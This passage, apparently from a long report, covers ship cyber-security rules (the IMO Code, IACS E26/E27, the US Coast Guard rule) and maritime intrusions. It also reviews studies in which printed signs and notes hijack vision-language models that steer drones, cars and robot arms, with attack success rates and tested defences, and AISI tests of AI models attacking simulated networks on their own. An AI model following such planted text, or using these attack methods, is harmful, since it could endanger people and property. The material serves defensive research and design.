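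The Code covers cargo ships, and the IMO invites governments to apply it as far as practicable to those under 500 gross tons. The Code does not apply to warships or other government vessels on non-commercial service. It therefore excludes autonomous passenger ferries and naval drones, two of the more active areas of development.

Under the Code, each ship needs a safety certificate, and its shore control centre needs a separate certificate for every ship it operates. Surveyors should test the connection between them. The Code calls for measures to prevent unauthorised access and detect intrusions. Both ends of the link should also check that data is intact and comes from an authenticated source. IMO points designers to more detailed industry requirements for the equipment, but the Code sets goals and gives few numbers. For example, it does not specify how long a ship may wait before treating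 a link as lost, so each flag state has to judge whether a designer's answer is safe.

One human master must be responsible for the ship at all times and have the means to intervene when necessary. The master may work ashore, but must be aboard if anyone else is. The Code also calls for a simple override that takes effect immediately and is independent of the navigation system.

A master ashore needs a working link to use that override. If an attacker jams every link, the master is still responsible for the ship but cannot command it, and can rely only on the route and fallback states approved before it sailed.

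## 2017 to 2027: rules that make ship security compulsory

The MASS Code for crewless ships stays voluntary until 2032, but owners of crewed ships already have some compulsory duties. In June 2017 the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted resolution MSC.428(98). Shipping companies already had to keep a safety management system, meaning written procedures for running their ships safely, and the resolution added cyber risk to it. The resolution has applied to ships in service since 1 January 2021, according to Cyprus Shipping News' *IACS adopts new requirements on cyber safety* (2022). Inspectors could then ask how a company dealt with cyber risk, but the company largely decided for itself how to do so.

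In 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya spread through the IT systems of Maersk, the Danish container line. The Maritime Executive's *The VL Prosperity Breach* puts the loss at $250 million to $300 million. Container terminals around the world stopped work because they relied on those systems to schedule and track every movement. MarineLink's *Navigating the "Third Era" of Maritime Cyber Risk* (2026) notes that the ships themselves could still manoeuvre safely. NotPetya is good evidence that an intrusion can be extremely costly without reaching a ship's machinery, but it is not evidence either way on whether an outsider could take control of a ship.

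### The IMO's guidelines

The committee also approved guidelines on cyber risk in June 2017 and has revised them several times. The current version, IMO's *Guidelines on Maritime Cyber Risk Management* (2026), dates from 28 May 2026. It advises companies to put a named person or body in charge of cyber security, keep an inventory of each ship's digital systems, give every user unique credentials, replace default passwords, separate OT networks from IT, and train all employees every year.

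The guidelines describe these controls as the minimum but only recommend them. They also list more detailed requirements from classification societies, which readers can choose to use.

### Which ships E26 and E27 bind

Classification societies write technical rules for ships and inspect ships against them. Most large merchant ships need a society's certificate to trade. The main societies belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), which adopted two cyber security requirements in April 2022 and replaced both with revised versions before the originals took effect. UR E26, *Cyber resilience of ships* (2023), covers the ship as a whole, and UR E27, *Cyber resilience of on-board systems and equipment* (2023), covers individual equipment such as an engine control system.

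The rules are mandatory for passenger ships on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 gross tons or more on international voyages, and mobile offshore drilling units, among others. Fishing vessels, warships and smaller cargo ships may use them as guidance.

The requirements apply to a ship if its owner and shipyard signed the building contract on or after 1 July 2024. A tanker ordered in June 2024 and delivered in 2027 is therefore exempt, even if it is newer than a tanker that has to comply.

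### Zones and logins

E26 requires the shipyard to group a ship's OT into zones and allow only approved traffic between them. Navigation equipment cannot share a zone with machinery or cargo systems. Safety systems need their own zones and separate network hardware. At the Saudi petrochemical plant, this would have put a boundary with traffic checks between the intruders and the safety system. Crew internet and office networks count as untrusted and must also have separate hardware.

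The requirements are weaker inside a zone. E27 lists 30 security capabilities for all equipment and 11 more for equipment that communicates with untrusted networks. For wired links, only the additional 11 include authenticating other devices and protecting messages cryptographically. If a tiller and a steering controller share a zone, the controller may still accept a forged order for 30 degrees of rudder if the order's checksum is correct. IACS relies on the zone boundary to keep intruders out. E27's headings describe much of the basic list as protection against "casual or coincidental" access, misuse and manipulation, which is a low standard for defending against an intruder who works for a government.

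E27 also requires equipment to authenticate its human users and limit each to the rights they need for their duties. But E26 does not require a separate identity for each person, so several engineers can share one account. This falls short of the IMO's advice, and the log may not show who changed a setting. E26 also lets the yard omit the login from screens that operators need immediately, if the screens are in an area with controlled access. This is sensible on the bridge, where an officer avoiding a collision should not have to type a password.

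### Remote access

Tierney found that some equipment makers' remote connections went straight into a ship's core network. E26 forbids this on new ships. Equipment on board must not have an internet address that outsiders can reach, and anyone connecting from ashore needs a password and a second proof of identity. A responsible person aboard must also accept each connection before it opens. The crew can cut off the connection, and the ship keeps a log.

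An intruder who steals an engine maker's password still needs a second proof of identity and the consent of someone aboard to connect. But an engineer who is expecting a service call might accept the connection without checking, so the crew should confirm each session with the maker by phone. A crewless ship has no one aboard to give consent, so its designers would need a different safeguard.

### Local control, fallback and recovery

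Under E26, the computers and screens the crew needs for local control must be independent of the main control system. The yard must prove this by disconnecting every network from the local controls and then operating the machine. The crew must also be able to isolate a zone, for example by flipping a clearly marked switch or unplugging a cable, and the ship must carry a printed plan showing where to do it.

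E26 says that a system that can no longer do its job after an attack should fall back to a "stable, stopped condition", but it also allows the system to transfer control to another system or a person. E27 requires equipment to be able to set its outputs to a chosen state: no power, the last value, or a fixed value. If a ship is halfway through a turn with its rudder at 20 degrees to port, holding the last value keeps it turning in a circle, while a fixed value of zero sends it straight on, perhaps towards the bank. Switching off a ballast pump is usually safe.

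The owner must also write a recovery plan that sets how long the crew may take to restore a system and how much recent data the ship can lose. If a controller can lose no more than a day of settings, a weekly backup is not enough. Equipment must be able to restart from a read-only copy of its software, which malware on the ship cannot alter. Before these requirements, the industry had given very little thought to detecting intrusions, responding to them and recovering from them, according to Pen Test Partners' *IACS UR E26 and E27 guidance*.

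### Records and witnessed tests

Before delivery, the yard tests the ship's defences in front of a surveyor from the classification society. The yard floods the networks with traffic, checks which connections the firewalls allow, and disconnects zones to see whether the machinery keeps working. The society can waive many of these tests if the supplier's equipment has already passed them ashore.

After delivery, annual surveys rely on records. Surveyors don't witness tests again until the ship renews its class certificate, normally every five years, and even then some tests are compulsory only if the equipment has changed.

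| Subject | Test before delivery | Repeat at class renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Inspect or scan the network and check what crosses each boundary | Yes |
| Remote access | Show that a connection needs a second proof of identity and consent aboard | Yes |
| Local control | Disconnect all networks and operate the machine | Only after changes |
| Isolating a zone | Disconnect the zone and check that its systems still work | Only after changes |
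| Backup and restore | Demonstrate the supplier's procedures | Only after changes |

Suppose a ship is delivered in January 2027, and in March 2028 a technician runs a cable from the crew's Wi-Fi router to an engine monitoring computer without telling anyone. The network diagram will still look correct at every annual survey, and the cable may go unnoticed until the scan in January 2032, nearly four years later. A surveyor who spent an hour each year comparing the cables with the diagram might find it much sooner.

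The table's priorities are also strange. The crew would use local control and isolation to end a takeover, yet a ship whose equipment has not changed can go for decades without testing either one again in front of a surveyor. E26 does tell owners to hold drills, and a careful owner would include both in them.

The shipyard normally does the design work and these first tests. In *Rules for engagement on ship cyber security*, Hassan and Schierholz, who work for the equipment maker ABB, cite a 2025 survey in which only 17 percent of shipyards felt they had enough in-house expertise to design and build a cyber-secure vessel.

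### Older ships and software patches

These requirements don't cover existing ships, which often serve for more than 25 years. Hassan and Schierholz write that no clear mandatory technical requirements apply to ships operating before July 2024, even when owners refit them. ABB has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells upgrades for such ships, but the dates in E26 support it.

A rough calculation gives the scale. Assume that owners replace 4 percent of the fleet each year and that the first ships under E26 entered service in mid-2026:

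share covered by mid-2031 = 5 years × 4% = 20%

share covered by mid-2036 = 10 years × 4% = 40%

Most ships at sea would still be exempt in 2036.

Software patches pose a different difficulty because each one changes a system that the society has approved. E27 requires suppliers to test their updates, explain what each one affects, and say whether their product works with updates to the operating system it runs on. Under E26, changes must follow the procedures in another IACS document, UR E22, and the owner must keep the approved documents up to date. Neither E26 nor E27 sets a deadline for producing a patch. If a supplier needs 60 days to test a fix and the ship then takes 30 days to reach a port with a technician, the flaw remains unpatched for 90 days after it becomes public.

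Requiring a new approval for every patch would lengthen that delay, while a loose rule would let untested software run the engine. A reasonable compromise is to accept the supplier's tests for routine fixes and require a witnessed test when a patch changes how a machine behaves or what it connects to. Hassan and Schierholz add that the societies do not recognise one another's cyber certificates, so a supplier may need several approvals for the same product.

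### The US Coast Guard rule

The United States has gone further by imposing legal duties on ships of any age. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) sets minimum requirements for US-flagged vessels, offshore facilities and ports. It covers those that already needed a security plan under American law (Baker and Echols, *Understanding the Coast Guard’s Cybersecurity Rule*, 2025).

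| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 16 July 2025 | The rule takes effect, and owners must report cyber incidents to the National Response Center |
| 12 January 2026 | Staff with access to IT or OT must have had cyber security training |
| 16 July 2027 | Owners must have appointed a cybersecurity officer, assessed their systems and submitted a plan |

The plan has to include automatic lockout after repeated failed logins, a register of the hardware and software that the owner allows on board, and protected logs (Malynn, 2026, *Understanding the U.S. Coast Guard’s Maritime Cybersecurity Framework*). The cybersecurity officer arranges annual audits and reports incidents.

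Fines can reach $43,527, according to a Houston security firm quoted in MarineLink's *As USCG Cyber Rules Loom, Assessing Security Risks of Crew Connectivity*. That is small compared with the cost of running a large ship, so owners are likely to worry more about the Coast Guard's power to stop a ship from leaving port.

### Why a foreign-flagged tanker has fewer duties

A ship follows the law of its flag state, the country that registers it. The Coast Guard applied the 2027 deadlines only to American ships and left foreign ones to the IMO guidelines and their own flag states.

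On 17 July 2027, a US-registered tanker in Galveston will need a cybersecurity officer, a cybersecurity assessment and a cybersecurity plan. A Liberian-registered tanker in the same port will need none of these under the US rule, even if it carries the same cargo. It may have to meet E26 if its owner ordered it recently. Otherwise, it may have no detailed technical requirements for cybersecurity.

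The Liberian ship does have to report an intrusion, because US regulations now treat a cyber incident as a "hazardous condition", like other dangers to a ship or port. According to The Maritime Executive, a foreign ship must immediately tell the nearest Captain of the Port, the Coast Guard officer responsible for the area, and include the incident in its notice of arrival. This requirement applied to *VL Prosperity*, the tanker that US investigators boarded in August 2026.

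This duty gives the Coast Guard time to meet a compromised ship before it enters a crowded channel. It does not keep intruders out, and it works only if the crew notices the intrusion. The Coast Guard has also said it will look more closely at the cyber security of visiting foreign ships.

### The argument over cost

During the rulemaking, some in the industry asked the Coast Guard to exempt inland towing vessels and barges, which often have few digital systems. The Coast Guard refused. According to Baker and Echols, it replied that even minimal systems can expose a vessel's position or people's personal details. Every owner must therefore assess its systems, but one with little equipment can write a shorter plan. An owner who finds a measure impractical can apply for a waiver or propose an equivalent.

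The reply is only partly convincing. A leaked crew list is much less dangerous than losing control of the rudder, and intruders cannot take over a barge that has no computers. But a computer may control the engines and steering of a towboat pushing fuel barges, and the owner has to check to know whether an outsider could reach them. It therefore makes sense to require everyone to do the assessment and to keep the plan in proportion to the findings.

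The Coast Guard also invited comments on delaying the requirements for US-flagged vessels by two to five years, as Insurance Journal's *Safeguarding the Marine Transportation System* (2025) reported. As of September 2026, the July 2027 date had not changed. The Houston firm warned that small operators, which often have one or two IT staff, were putting off the work and could face a bottleneck. The firm sells help with compliance, so it benefits from urgency, but separating crew internet from machinery on an old ship does take time.

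### Changes after the 2026 tanker intrusions

In August 2026 the Coast Guard created an Office of Maritime Cybersecurity Policy to develop its cybersecurity rules. Mondaq connects the office with the new regulations and an earlier executive order on American shipping, though the timing suggests a response to the tanker intrusions. Creating the office does not extend the 2027 duties to foreign tankers.

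Congress was already considering the MTS CYBER Act, which Representative Addison McDowell introduced in February 2026. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, review whether the Coast Guard has enough money, staff and skill to enforce its rules. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, says the review would cover the Coast Guard's ability to check compliance on cargo ships. The bill authorises no new funding (Chemical Facility Security News, *HR 7625 Introduced*, 2026) and would place no new duty on shipowners.

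The House transportation committee approved the bill on 15 September 2026, after the first tanker intrusions. The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. Once it became law, the auditors would have 270 days to report. If it became law on 1 January 2027, their report would be due on 28 September, more than two months after owners had to submit their plans.

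## 2024 to 2026: AI inside the machine, and AI used by intruders

A conventional controller runs a program that engineers wrote for one machine. Researchers are now building robots directed by an AI model, so that an operator can give orders in ordinary sentences. The robot's camera can also pick up text that someone else wrote. Intruders can also use AI to search for flaws and break into networks. The evidence on both subjects comes from consumer robots, laboratory tests and simulated networks on land, and none of it comes from ships.

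### From words and pictures to movement

Suppose an operator tells a robot arm on deck to move a coil of rope to the port locker. The arm uses a vision-language model, an AI that takes in text and pictures and answers in text. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a model works. One part turns the camera picture into numbers, and another turns the order into numbers of the same kind. A language model combines the two and writes a reply. When the model works as a planner, the reply is a command such as "stop" or a short list of steps, and conventional software controls the motors.

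A vision-language-action model skips the written plan and produces movements directly, for example as small changes to the angle of each joint several times a second.

Words painted on the locker door can affect the model's reply through the picture, much as typed words do. Once the model has combined the picture with the operator's order, nothing reliably separates that order from a stranger's writing. A Modbus controller similarly has no way to check who sent a command. Developers can train a model to give the operator priority, but training only makes the model less likely to follow the wrong person, whereas an access check refuses everyone who lacks the right credentials.

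An intruder may not need to mislead the model at all. The table uses an uncrewed boat to show three routes to control.

| Route | Example | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaws around the model, such as weak passwords, update channels or cloud permissions | An intruder logs in to the maker's server and commands the boat | Access control and segmentation |
| False sensor data | A transmitter gives the boat a false position | Comparison with independent sensors |
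| Misleading instructions | A sign on a pier tells the boat to come alongside | A separate check on what the boat may do |

### Ordinary flaws in Unitree and DJI robots

The Chinese company Unitree makes two- and four-legged walking robots. In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published an attack on the Bluetooth link that owners use to set up its robots. According to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), the G1, H1 and R1 humanoids and the four-legged Go2 and B2 were vulnerable. All of them used the same built-in encryption key. The set-up software also failed to check its input properly, which let an attacker within Bluetooth range run commands with full administrator rights.

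The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) adds that a compromised robot might be able to spread the attack to others nearby. It also lists a separate flaw in the older Go1, a kind of backdoor that allowed remote surveillance without a login.

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) assessed Unitree more favorably. It gave the G1 a B+, largely because the researchers could not break one of the robot's two layers of encryption, although they recovered a fixed key for the other. The grade offers owners little reassurance, because an intruder who already has administrator rights may not need to break the stronger layer. Anyone standing close enough on the quay could attack a deck machine that had the same Bluetooth flaw.

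In early 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to use a game controller to drive his Romo, a robot vacuum cleaner from the Chinese drone maker DJI. Fortune (2026) reports that he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the digital token that proved he owned it. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could remotely watch their camera feeds, switch on their microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. TechRadar reports that he could also control the machines.

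The encryption worked properly (DroneXL, 2026). The fault was in the server that relayed messages, which had no list of the machines each account could use. It authenticated Azdoufal but did not check what he was authorised to do.

TechSpot reports that DJI fixed the flaw shortly after Azdoufal alerted the company. DJI said it had already been working on a fix but had not yet deployed it everywhere. It also said very few people had exploited the flaw, nearly all of them security researchers. Azdoufal later found further weaknesses. DJI promised a $30,000 reward for the discovery, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026).

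Azdoufal could command the vacuums, but this was not takeover, because an owner could still pick one up or switch it off. A company that ran crewless ships through one server could make the same mistake with nobody aboard to intervene, which is another reason for each ship to check an account's authority itself.

The Unitree and DJI attacks did not involve misleading an AI model, so a designer who concentrates on the model could easily miss flaws like these.

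### Signs that redirect a vehicle

False sensor data misleads a model about its surroundings, much as a false satellite position misleads a track-keeping system. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists a study in which researchers injected false signals into the sensors of robots run by vision-language-action models. They tested the attack in simulation and on a real robot.

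A misleading sign is harder to catch by comparing sensors. The sign really is there, and the camera shows it accurately.

Burbano and colleagues measured how often such signs work. Their attacker could place a sign in view of the vehicle's camera, but could not touch the vehicle or enter its network. The researchers used a second AI model to suggest wordings and a search program to choose colours. They tested the signs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and on InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download.

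In the picture tests, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, a police drone had to find a particular patrol car, and a car had to respond safely to traffic and pedestrians. The researchers had not used these pictures when designing the signs. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
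|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a patrol car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robot car, sign at the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often gave the wrong answer even when no sign was present, so adding the sign raised its rate of wrong answers in the driving test by only about 18 percentage points. The sign had a much larger effect on GPT-4o.

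The last two rows come from tests with a real robot car. The researchers put a second car in its path, so the correct command was to stop, and photographed printed signs through the first car's camera in different lighting. The percentages are based on the model's commands, not on collisions. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation described the risk of hitting something, then gave the sign as a reason to think that moving forward was safe.

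The researchers also simulated the drone's full descent. It landed on the safe roof every time when there was no sign, and on the dangerous roof in 92 percent of runs when there was one. Signs in Chinese and Spanish could also redirect the driving model, so bystanders might not understand what a sign was for.

An attacker may not need to know the robot's task. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports high success rates for signs designed without knowledge of the user's request.

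### Testing three defences

Burbano and colleagues discussed defences but did not test them. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested three defences. They photographed a table with plastic fruit and vegetables and three coloured baskets, then asked three AI models where a robot arm should put a fruit. A printed note on the table carried either one of 20 misleading messages or a harmless greeting.

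The researchers tried 21 notes with three table layouts, three wordings of the order and three models, and repeated each combination ten times:

21 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 10 = 5,670 trials

Each model returned a plan, but no robot arm moved. The harmless greeting never changed the result. The table shows how often the misleading notes succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
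| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Tell the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Ask the same model to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Mask all text in the picture first | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Notes that looked like ordinary labels always failed. Notes written as if from an operator, a safety system or the robot's own software succeeded in 57 to 80 percent of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the wording of the order. Spelling out the sorting rule made these two models easier to mislead overall, because a note could then replace the rule. In 99.9 percent of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low figure to less attention to text in the scene and warn that a more conspicuous note might work better.

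The averages overstate how well the first defence works, because a real attacker would choose the notes that still work. Even after the researchers told GPT-4o to ignore text in the scene, it followed two of the notes every time under one wording of the order.

Masking stopped every attack in 5,400 trials, but these covered only 540 different combinations, and the software must find the text before it can mask it. With masking, a deck robot could also no longer read the hazard label on a container, or a boat the name on a buoy. Burbano and colleagues raise a similar objection for cars, which sometimes need to obey a sign held up by a road worker.

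All these models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer ones may resist the same notes better, or they may read small text more reliably and so be easier to mislead.

### Separating proposals from permission

When Samarakoon and colleagues had a model check its own plan, the check used the same picture as the planning, so a note that misled the model during planning could also mislead it during the check. A simple program that does not read text is a better checker. It allows an action proposed by the AI model only if the action meets fixed rules on speed, distance, position and the operator's order. Simplex similarly uses a trusted monitor to check a complex controller.

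Engineers can test a short program thoroughly and may be able to prove it correct, but they cannot do either for a large AI model, whose response to a new sign is hard to predict.

A program of this kind would have helped in some of the experiments. On the robot car, a range sensor and a rule against driving towards a nearby obstacle would have blocked the command to go. On the fruit table, two of the three orders named only the blue basket, so the program could have rejected any plan that used another basket. The program would need to receive the order directly from the operator, because a misled model might pass on the note's version of the order.

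The drone's choice of roof is harder because a simple program cannot easily tell an empty roof from a crowded one. The designer could restrict emergency landings to places that a person approved before the flight, as the master of a crewless ship can approve a waiting area.

An uncrewed boat might be required to stay within 200 metres of its route and at least 40 metres from any structure except its approved berth. Someone on another pier could hold up a sign to lure it in.

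| The model's proposal | The program's response |
|---|---|
| Slow down for a fishing boat | Permits it |
| Come alongside the other pier | Refuses, because the boat would pass the 40-metre limit |
| Wait on the route, 100 metres from the pier | Permits it, even if the sign caused the proposal |

The sign can still delay the boat but cannot bring it alongside. The program limits the harm from a bad proposal without improving the model's judgement, so a time limit on unexplained stops, followed by a call to the operator, would help.

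A vision-language-action model produces no written plan to inspect, so the program has to check the movements instead. It has to limit their speed and force and also check where each one will leave the machine, because a series of small movements within those limits can still swing a load over someone's head.

As with Simplex, the intruder must not be able to reach the program or its sensors. Otherwise, an intruder who gained administrator rights through the Unitree flaw could switch the program off.

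### Whether AI lowers the skill an intruder needs

Attacks on machinery are rare partly because few intruders know enough about it. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) suggested that AI could lower the threshold for attacks, especially in their early steps. Azdoufal's discovery fits that prediction, but DJI's mistake was basic, and he was already a software engineer, so his case does not show what a novice could do.

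The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published more systematic tests. It gives AI models access to cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) and measures how far the models get without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers a newer version of it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), also from AISI, reports results for OpenAI's models in December.

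| Range | Model | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
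| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Cooling Tower is the range most relevant to ships because it includes operational technology. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT section, so its failure was not evidence that it would struggle with industrial equipment. The newer version finished the range three times.

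Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. Three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. If the rate is 30 percent and an intruder can make five independent attempts without anyone noticing:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Zero Energy had stronger defences than the earlier ranges, and AISI had not planted a route for the models to find. The models had to discover weaknesses and build their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

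The models had several advantages, however. AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody monitored the network for intruders, and one set of Windows protections was off. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error also gave them more initial access than AISI intended, though no login credentials. Peter Haigh of the UK National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

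*AgentCyberRange* (2026) used a separate set of ranges and also found that leading models could complete a significant share of realistic attack tasks. Epoch AI cites the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe, even though the model matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks. This is a fair reason to avoid alarm, but the absence of a catastrophe after one launch is weak evidence about what intruders will do later, especially if they obtain models without safeguards.

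AISI did not measure how much the models help a human intruder, which would be the most direct test of whether they lower the skill required. But when a model completes an attack alone, the person running it has little technical work to do. AI has therefore probably lowered the skill needed to spread through an ordinary company network, for someone who already has a way in and a capable model that won't refuse the task. The evidence is weaker for attacks on machinery, where AISI recorded three successful runs, all by one model on one range.

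### From a simulated range to a ship

AISI's result on Zero Energy counts as entry to IT, the lowest level of compromise, because the goal was administrative control of Windows computers. Cooling Tower extends to industrial controls. Neither range tested takeover, because neither had an operator trying to regain control of a machine.

A ship would be harder to attack in some ways. Its satellite link may be slow or fail partway through the attack, and its controllers may be unlike anything in the range. The differences between ships that Tierney observed offer less protection if a model can work out unfamiliar systems quickly, as the models did on Zero Energy. But they did so by forming ideas and testing them. On a live ship, a failed test might stop a pump or set off an alarm, and the crew could disconnect the network and switch to local control.

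In other ways, a ship may be an easier target. It is unlikely to carry a security team, and its software may be years out of date. Zero Energy signed or encrypted its internal traffic, but many ships' control networks do neither.

Haigh advised organisations to find and fix flaws within hours, which is impossible for a ship that has to wait months for a patch and a technician. He also advised taking systems offline if their owners cannot patch or monitor them. This is more practical at sea, because an old engine controller can keep running the engine without a connection to the satellite terminal.

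## March 2025 to July 2026: intrusions and flaws found on working ships

Intrusions reported on working ships between March 2025 and July 2026 mostly reached satellite terminals and office computers. Researchers also found flaws that might have let an outsider command engines and rudders, but there is no public evidence that an intruder has used them that way.

### Lab Dookhtegan and the Iranian fleet

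In March 2025 a hacking group called Lab Dookhtegan claimed to have cut the communications of 116 Iranian ships. It said 50 belonged to the National Iranian Tanker Company and 66 to the country's main cargo line, and that full repairs would take weeks. The Maritime Executive's *Cyber Hackers Claim to Have Disabled Iranian Ship Communications* notes that nobody could independently verify the claims, although experts considered the group credible because of its earlier attacks.

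Accounts differ on how the group got in. The security firm Cydome guessed that the group had logged in to the ships' satellite terminals with factory-set passwords. ThreatBeat's *The Unwitting Fleet* says the group broke into Fanava, an Iranian satellite communications company that served the fleet.

The evidence about Fanava is better for a second attack, in August 2025. Paganini reports in *Lab Dookhtegan hacking group disrupts communications on dozens of Iranian ships* (2025) that it affected at least 39 tankers and 25 cargo ships. The group published screenshots to show that it had full administrator rights on satellite terminals. According to The Maritime Executive's *Maritime Cyberattacks Doubled in 2025* (2026), the group took control of the fleet's internet telephone service, stole company documents, and finally overwrote the memory of the ships' modems, so the hardware had to be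 replaced. The Maritime Executive's *Hackers Disable Iranian Merchant Shipping Communications* reports that neither shipping company acknowledged any effect on its operations.

The remedy depends on which of the two routes the intruder took. If it was a factory-set password, the owner can change the password on each terminal. That may not help against an intruder who has taken over the supplier, because the supplier can already manage the terminals. The ship then needs a second link from a different company.

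Public evidence shows that the group entered IT systems and did lasting damage to the modems, but not that it reached an engine, a rudder or a valve. ThreatBeat also writes that AIS tracking of the ships stopped in March. That claim needs separate evidence, because AIS has its own radio and would keep transmitting after the satellite terminal was lost.

A crew that loses its satellite link can still sail the ship and use ordinary marine radio. A fleet of crewless ships with one satellite supplier would be much worse off, because every ship would enter its fallback state at about the same time. If the attacker had also destroyed the modems, ships without another link would stay out of contact until technicians reached them.

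### The ferry *Fantastic*

On 12 December 2025, officers from the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service, boarded the Italian ferry *Fantastic* in the Mediterranean port of Sète and detained two crew members. Italian authorities had warned France that the ship's computers might have been infected with a remote access tool (RAT), which lets someone elsewhere operate the computer it runs on.

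Two days later one of the men, a Latvian, was in custody and facing charges, while the other, a Bulgarian, was released without charge. CNEWS's *Il aurait pu diriger le navire à distance* (2025) reports that Paris prosecutors opened an investigation into three suspected offences: an organised attack on a data-processing system in the interests of a foreign power, criminal conspiracy, and possession of equipment or software for such an attack.

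The prosecutors did not name the foreign power. According to TRT World's *Malware on ferry triggers espionage alarm in France*, the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called the case "very serious" and hinted at Russia by saying one country was very often behind foreign interference. The Latvian's lawyer called talk of Russian involvement "superfluous" and said the case would prove less worrying than it first seemed.

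A RAT on an office computer gives an intruder control of that computer. To steer the ferry from a distance, as French headlines suggested someone could have done, an intruder would also need a connection from that computer to the steering network. The authorities have not said publicly that one existed. They sealed the ferry while they checked it, seized several items, and let it sail once they had ruled out any danger to the people aboard.

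The malware may not have run on the ship's own computers. *Crewmember Arrested for Planting "Foreign" Malware on Italian Ferry* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) reports that the operator, GNV, said it had found a RAT on systems aboard and "neutralized" it "without consequences". Talia's *Italian ship detained in France had malware on board* cites a report in *Le Parisien* that agents found the two men with a device carrying the malware. GNV's account supports access to the ship's IT systems, but no higher level of access. If the malware never left the device, the intruder did not reach the IT systems either.

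Tom's Hardware's *French ferry malware arrest exposes fragile boundaries between ship IT and navigation* reports that an investigating judge in Paris took over the case. A charge at this stage of a French case means that the judge sees serious or consistent evidence against the suspect, but it is not a finding of guilt. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *US tracking cyberthreats against nearly 20 ships worldwide* still called the affair a "possible cyberattack" and gave no outcome for the charges.

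The allegation is useful to designers even without a verdict, because a crew member can carry a device past the satellite terminal and its firewall. The networks inside the ship therefore need their own boundaries.

### A cargo system on the wrong network

Remote-access malware is common on ships, so finding it is weak evidence of a plan to seize one. Russell Kempley heads CyberOwl, a company that monitors networks on working ships. In an interview for Holt's *When the Hacker Comes Aboard*, he estimated that such programs make up more than 60 percent of the malware his company detects. The first intruder often sells the access to someone else, who may want to steal data or demand a ransom. The Straits Times reported that the malware came aboard on a storage device in more than half of the attempted intrusions CyberOwl detected.

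On one container ship, CyberOwl found remote-access malware on the business computers. It also found that someone had wrongly connected a cargo system to the same network. That system received the list of containers and calculated how to distribute their weight. Kempley stressed that CyberOwl had no evidence that the intruder meant to attack the cargo system, and that the malware would still have had to get past several barriers to cause physical harm.

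The case is therefore an entry to IT with a possible path further in. It also shows that an intruder may not need to command a machine to endanger a ship. As a simplified example, take a container ship that weighs 20,000 tonnes with its cargo. An intruder swaps heavy and light containers in the loading data, and as a result the ship carries 1,000 tonnes 15 metres higher than its officers believe:

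rise in the centre of gravity = 1,000 × 15 / 20,000 = 0.75 m

If the officers planned to keep the centre of gravity one metre below the height at which the ship would no longer float upright, the real margin would be 25 centimetres. The total weight would be unchanged, so the marks on the hull would show the expected depth. An unusually slow roll would be a warning. A better check is to compare the loading data with weights that the terminal measured and sent by a separate route.

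The remedy for the wrong connection is simpler, because the crew can unplug it once they know it exists.

### SmartShipWeb and account recovery

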